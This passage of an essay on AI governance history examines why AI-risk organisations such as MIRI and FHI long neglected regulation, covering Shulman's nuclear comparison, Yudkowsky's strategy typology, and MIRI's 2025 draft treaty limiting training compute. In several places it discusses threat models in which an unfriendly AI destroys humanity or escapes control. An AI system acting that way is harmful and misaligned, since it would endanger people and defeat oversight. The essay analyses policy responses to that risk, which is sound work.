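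Research ethics boards for AI exist on a small scale. Since 2020 Stanford University has required applicants for some AI grants to pass a review of their project's possible harm to society. Some companies have internal committees, and one at OpenAI can delay the release of a model. No government requires an outside board to approve AGI research before it begins. McGinnis's proposal for research grants has had more success. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy offered $20 million for research on safe AI systems, and Britain's institute began funding alignment research in 2025.

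No treaty like the one Wilson proposed exists. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, legally binds countries that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and largely exempts research on systems not yet in use. The UN's scientific panel can report reasonable grounds for concern, but states have no duty to act on its findings. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI, and that existing rules deal with matters such as privacy and consumer safety instead of the threat to humanity's existence. The second claim is a little too sweeping, since the EU's code of practice for the largest models covers loss of control. Llerena (2024) described his article as among the first to propose a global regime focused on AGI and other high-risk AI, eleven years after Wilson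 proposed his broader treaty.

The Californian company with the self-improving program would still not need permission to start. A 2025 state law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but only if they train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company below that threshold could continue without telling the state anything.

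## Why AI-risk organisations made little use of these proposals

The Singularity Institute knew about several of these proposals, including Hibbard's and Goertzel's, and the 2013 survey it published under its new name, MIRI, covered many more. Yet hardly any of them affected the organisation's plans.

### Plans and money before 2014

The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) names three strategies: solving open problems in the theory of Friendly AI, attracting people and money, and running the organisation better. It lists dozens of tasks, including looking for researchers at mathematics competitions, redesigning the website and publishing a whistleblower policy. None of the tasks concerns law, regulation or governments. If donations rose by $500,000, the Institute intended to hire two more researchers, run a summer programme for young mathematicians, offer prizes and host professors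 on sabbatical.

According to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024), MIRI mainly built communities interested in existential risk and better reasoning from about 2006 to 2012, and concentrated on mathematical research from 2013. Policy was not its main focus in any period before 2023. Jaan Tallinn, one of its most important donors, told GiveWell (2011) that MIRI's greatest contribution by far had been to point out the problem of Friendly AI in the first place.

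The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also started late on policy. Dafoe (2017), a political scientist helping to build a policy group there, repeated a colleague's remark that work on AI strategy was at the stage AI safety work had reached two years earlier. At that time, he said, only a handful of people in the world had been thinking about AI safety full-time.

### Shulman's comparison with nuclear weapons

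The main exception was Carl Shulman's research at the Singularity Institute. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Shulman considered a standard objection to slowing AI down, which was that countries would compete and regulation would fail, as efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons sometimes had. He asked how far the comparison held.

Shulman and Armstrong (2011) argued that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. One more nuclear power adds limited danger, because other states can deter it. An AI able to start an intelligence explosion would endanger everyone, either through an accident or by giving its owner overwhelming power. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so gaps of several years between rivals are normal. If AI made research 100 times faster, a six-month lead would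 be worth 50 years of ordinary progress, and the leader might be able to disarm its rivals safely.

But an AI agreement would be harder to enforce. AI development requires no rare materials that inspectors could track, so they would have to watch scientists and computers throughout each country. Other states can punish a country that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a country that secretly started an intelligence explosion might soon be too strong to punish. Ordinary AI is also very useful, so a ban would mean giving up large benefits long before the danger was obvious. Shulman and Armstrong thought an outright ban would need strong evidence of a very high near-term risk. They were more hopeful about an agreement to avoid a race, develop AI more carefully and share the benefits.

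*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman at FHI, models such a race mathematically. Each team can improve its chance of finishing first by neglecting safety. The danger grows with the number of teams and with their hostility to one another, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It also grows when the teams have more information. A team that learns it is only just ahead has a reason to drop precautions it might have kept if it knew nothing about its rivals. This is a problem for arms control, which usually depends on openness, unless the agreement also limits what the teams may do.

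Neither project produced a draft rule or treaty, but they show that people inside the AI-risk organisations had thought seriously about international control by 2009 and had found arguments for it.

### Local and majoritarian strategies

The fullest argument for putting research ahead of politics is in the chapter that restarted the smiley-face dispute with Hibbard. Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate:

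- **Local:** A small group gathers enough talent, determination and money to complete a particular task.
- **Majoritarian:** Most members of a large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments, have to act in a certain way.
- **Unanimous:** Everyone has to cooperate, and one person or small group can ruin the plan.

Yudkowsky considered unanimous strategies impossible. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but they take decades, enormous effort and some luck, and history books mostly describe the movements that had an effect. He thought local strategies were usually the most practical. Raising $100 million, for example, is hard but far easier than bringing about global political change.

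Which kind of strategy would work for AI depends on what AI turns out to be able to do. He distinguished four cases:

| What AI can do | What people have to do |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a minority of unfriendly ones | Get most builders to make their AIs Friendly (majoritarian) |
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and one Friendly AI, helped by human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | Build one Friendly AI (local and fairly easy) |
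| The first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence can destroy humanity if it is unfriendly, or protect humanity if it is Friendly | Make the first one Friendly (local but very difficult) |
| One unfriendly AI can destroy humanity despite the Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Prevent anyone from ever building an unfriendly AI (unanimous, so impossible) |

Yudkowsky saw some use for legislation in the majoritarian case, where it would be enough for most AIs to be Friendly. Laws could make researchers publish their plans for keeping AI Friendly, or penalise those whose AIs did damage. These laws could help even though some people would break them. But if the first AI determined the outcome, a single lawbreaker could be fatal.

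He expected sharp jumps in intelligence, so he chose to prepare for the difficult local case. He also thought that a team prepared for a jump could switch to a majoritarian strategy if AI improved slowly, whereas a strategy designed for slow improvement would fail catastrophically if a jump came.

The fallback conflicts with his own view of politics. If a political movement takes decades, people who wait to see how fast AI improves may start one too late.

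The comparison with raising $100 million also leaves out the chance that the money would be enough. Suppose a team has a 50% chance of raising it, but then only a 1% chance of building a Friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one. Its overall chance of success is 0.5%. If a campaign had a 2% chance of winning a global limit on AI, and the limit had a 30% chance of leading to safety, its overall chance would be slightly better, at 0.6%. The argument for local strategies therefore depends on being fairly optimistic about the research.

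Yudkowsky wrote that whether one defector could cause a global catastrophe was a fact of nature, like the speed of light. But governments can influence what it costs to build a dangerous AI and who can get the equipment, and the number of people able to defect depends on both. If only five organisations have the necessary computers, only those five have to sign a "unanimous" agreement.

### MIRI's change of strategy

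In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for governments to stop all large new AI training runs indefinitely and enforce the halt worldwide through an international agreement. MIRI adopted a similar goal that year. In its 2024 update, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research.

MIRI gave two reasons: it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it had become more hopeful about governments. Nate Soares, one of its leaders, had written in December 2020 that the research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 later turned out to be more capable than some staff had expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years.

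Meanwhile, the public and officials responded to warnings better than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week. Hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer asked attendees how likely they thought AI was to lead to doomsday.

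MIRI remained pessimistic, writing that such efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to work. If governments refused to stop AI, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop it later. Not all of its staff agreed with the change. One wrote in a footnote that research was MIRI's greater strength, and that over the next one to three years she expected more from influencing AI companies than from regulation.

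*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argued that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published MIRI's draft of a treaty. It has the following limits, including one on further training of existing models that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes:

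| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Keeping more computing power in one place than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

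The strictest limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for "systemic risk", and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already used about four times as much computing as that limit allows. The limits on chips and on training support each other, because someone with a permitted cluster could not quickly train a prohibited model. A permitted cluster of sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

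The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each could block its main decisions. They would also restrict research into much more efficient training methods, because otherwise the same number of chips would produce increasingly capable AI. As a last resort, member states could attack a facility that was developing superintelligence.

### What each explanation predicts

Some explanations for the earlier lack of interest come from people who were involved, and others are later interpretations. They lead to different predictions:

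| Explanation | Where it comes from | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a hard takeoff | Durant Schoon in 2003, Yudkowsky in 2008 | A detailed rule fares no better than a vague one |
| Weak or vague proposals | Yudkowsky in 2003, about Hibbard and others | A detailed rule fares better |
| Distrust of government | Yudkowsky, 2000–2003 | Interest in regulation grows only when trust does |
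| Local strategies look easier | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Interest in politics grows when research looks hopeless |
| Tiny staffs | Later interpretation | More money leads to policy work |
| Fear of speeding up AI | Individual commenters | Organisations avoid attention, especially from governments |
| Mainstream doubt | An FHI researcher in 2012, MIRI in 2024 | Interest in regulation grows when outsiders take the danger seriously |
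| Separate communities | The 2013 survey, about its own scope | Organisations overlook outsiders' proposals but use those of people they know |

### Takeoff speed and the quality of the proposals

Yudkowsky had asked for a specific rule, but his opinion of regulation did not improve when Hibbard drafted one in May 2003. This is the closest thing to a test of why these organisations made little use of the proposals, and the result is what one would expect if beliefs about takeoff were decisive.

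But the experiment is a poor one, because Yudkowsky objected to the happiness clause, which he thought would be fatal even if AI developed slowly. His reaction is therefore also consistent with the proposals simply being bad.

But the bad happiness clause was a reason to rewrite Hibbard's draft, and the Institute showed no interest in doing so. His limits on computing and checks on chips would have worked just as well without the clause. MIRI's 2025 treaty similarly combines a computing limit, inspected sites and control of the chip supply, although nothing indicates that the idea came from him.

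Inspectors can also now look for specialised chips. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because the most advanced models need thousands of these expensive chips, which only a few companies can make. MIRI's 2024 update did not list this among its reasons for turning to policy, but MIRI's treaty depends on it.

Verification is still difficult. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found many similarities with nuclear inspections but thought states would probably accept less expense and intrusion for AI, because they did not yet consider it as serious a threat as nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) added that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology, and for that reason considered an agreement covering AI in general unlikely to succeed.

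More recent proposals show that people can believe in a hard takeoff and still support regulation. MIRI's draft treaty still warns that AI able to do its own research might produce far superhuman AI within months or a few years. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) starts from a similar fear and recommends closer oversight of data centres, ways to pause particular research and international agreements. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario of very rapid progress, published proposals for pacing American AI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) lists these proposals among its references.

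In a hard takeoff, regulation that waits for the first clear warning would come too late, but a law already in force might still work. To reject regulation on this ground, the Institute also had to assume that governments would not act in advance.

The organisations' other work also suggests that takeoff speed was only part of the reason. FHI's researchers thought a hard takeoff less certain than the Singularity Institute did, so they should have been keener on regulation. But one of them, answering the questions in *AI Risk and Opportunity* in 2012, thought attempts to stop people from building dangerous AI were unlikely to succeed and preferred to offer companies useful advice on safety. The LessWrong post *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?* ("FOOM" was the community's slang for a hard takeoff) considered what to do if progress was slower. It suggested using another AI, a "shield AI", to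 hunt down AIs that were becoming too powerful.

### Distrust of government

Yudkowsky's early advice to evade regulation and his later remarks about Congress show that he distrusted government. His distrust was mostly about competence, since he conceded in 2008 that legislation might help if AI developed in the right way.

MIRI's trust in officials increased before it changed its strategy. It reported that policymakers had responded reasonably and that the quality of discussion had greatly improved. But it still did not believe that officials could recognise a safe AI. Scher and colleagues wrote that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. In a footnote to its 2024 update, MIRI warned that regulators might find it hard to tell when it was safe to resume.

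The treaty is designed with this in mind, as its inspectors would count chips and measure training runs, which requires much less understanding than judging an AI's goals. Yudkowsky's case against review boards applied mainly to boards that prescribed designs, so distrust explains his opposition to design rules better than it explains his lack of interest in limits.

### Small budgets

MIRI and FHI each still had a budget of only about $1 million a year in August 2015, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). An organisation of that size could not have lobbied many governments, but that doesn't explain why none of the work it could afford was on policy. Notes of a February 2011 conversation (Open Philanthropy, 2011) mention a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet, partly to demonstrate that making sense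 of the world is a skill.

More money did not quickly lead to policy work either. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reported spending between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023, several times its 2015 budget. It adopted its policy objective only in 2023, and its communications team had just two people at the start of 2024. The campaign against autonomous weapons also started small, with four academics who found a larger organisation to do the lobbying.

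### Fear of speeding up AI

People had reasons to worry that a warning might do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom 2009) studied the risks of spreading true information, and a true statement that AI could give one country overwhelming power is an obvious candidate for such a risk. When a reader of Shulman's paper asked online whether anyone was drafting international rules, another advised against it because he thought that urging governments more strongly to restrict AI would make them more eager to build it. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, another LessWrong post, predicted that the American military would eventually seize an advanced private project from a company such as Google.

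This fear was real, but it is hard to show that it determined any decision. The Institute's 2011 plan does not mention it. The Institute also held a yearly conference for about 1,000 people, boasted of coverage in *Time* and the *New York Times*, and planned to seek more, which an organisation that wanted to avoid attention would be unlikely to do. It may have worried about governments more than the general public, but officials could read the same coverage. The FHI researcher who answered the strategy questions in 2012 saw little advantage in restricting discussion of most open problems, given how much people had already published.

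By 2023 the fear was probably a weaker reason for silence, because companies were already racing and governments had noticed, though MIRI did not give this as a reason for speaking out.

### Separate communities

Sotala and Yampolskiy noted in a footnote to their survey that the field was divided between a community concerned with AGI and another, in machine ethics, that mostly studied the uses of existing AI. They cited machine ethics work only where it seemed relevant and left out most work on military robots, which they regarded as a narrow special case.

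The choice was reasonable for a survey of catastrophic risk from AGI, but it meant that readers learned little about how the people studying military robots were getting their subject onto a diplomatic agenda. They succeeded in November 2013, four months after MIRI published the survey. The EURON roadmap had likewise not listed the Singularity Institute among related organisations.

Separation explains the response to the robot codes, the liability schemes and the weapons campaign much better than the response to proposals about superintelligence. It cannot explain what happened to proposals from people the Institute knew well. Institute members had read Hibbard closely and argued with him for weeks, and Muehlhauser and Salamon had discussed Goertzel's Nanny. The survey also covered regulation and described it as promising in the medium term.

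### Doubts about research and about politics

MIRI later explained that it had put much more hope in technical solutions because the difficulties of reaching and enforcing an international agreement had seemed so obvious. It wrote this while defending a new strategy, but documents from the time support the account. Asked how safety researchers should deal with governments and companies, the FHI researcher replied in 2012 that "beggars can't be choosers" and that the first task was to be taken seriously. He also warned against any publicity that made the subject look like an area for cranks. Only three years earlier, most of the AAAI panel had been sceptical about an intelligence explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers, who took the possibility seriously, doubted in 2010 that governments would prevent it, because they would fear that a foreign power would get there first.

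The two reasons MIRI gave in 2024 match the two sides of Yudkowsky's 2008 comparison. The local strategy had come to look much less likely to succeed, and the political one somewhat more likely. Losing hope in research was apparently not enough by itself to turn MIRI to policy. It had concluded by December 2020 that its main research programme had largely failed, but it spent 2021 and 2022 looking for other plans, helping other researchers and writing up its views. It turned to policy in 2023, when the public and officials began to listen. A better reception might not have been enough by itself either, since an organisation that still expected to solve the technical problem would have had less reason to ask governments to stop everyone.

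Mainstream doubt is therefore among the best-supported explanations, but the organisations had done little to find out how strong it was. MIRI admitted that the reaction in 2023 surprised it. Twenty years earlier, Congressman Sherman had raised superhuman AI without prompting from the Institute, and Congress had put a clause about it into law. One congressman's interest did not make a treaty likely, and in 2003 there was no ChatGPT to alarm people, but a few meetings with officials would have taken little effort and might have shown whether a more modest measure was possible.

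MIRI now gives a different answer to the objection that governments lack the will to act. In its 2026 summary, it argues that political will is often missing until a crisis, a near miss or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it, so someone should have a draft ready. It suggests that the United States and China begin by jointly promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then track their own chips, warn each other before major training runs and jointly test inspection methods before agreeing to binding limits.
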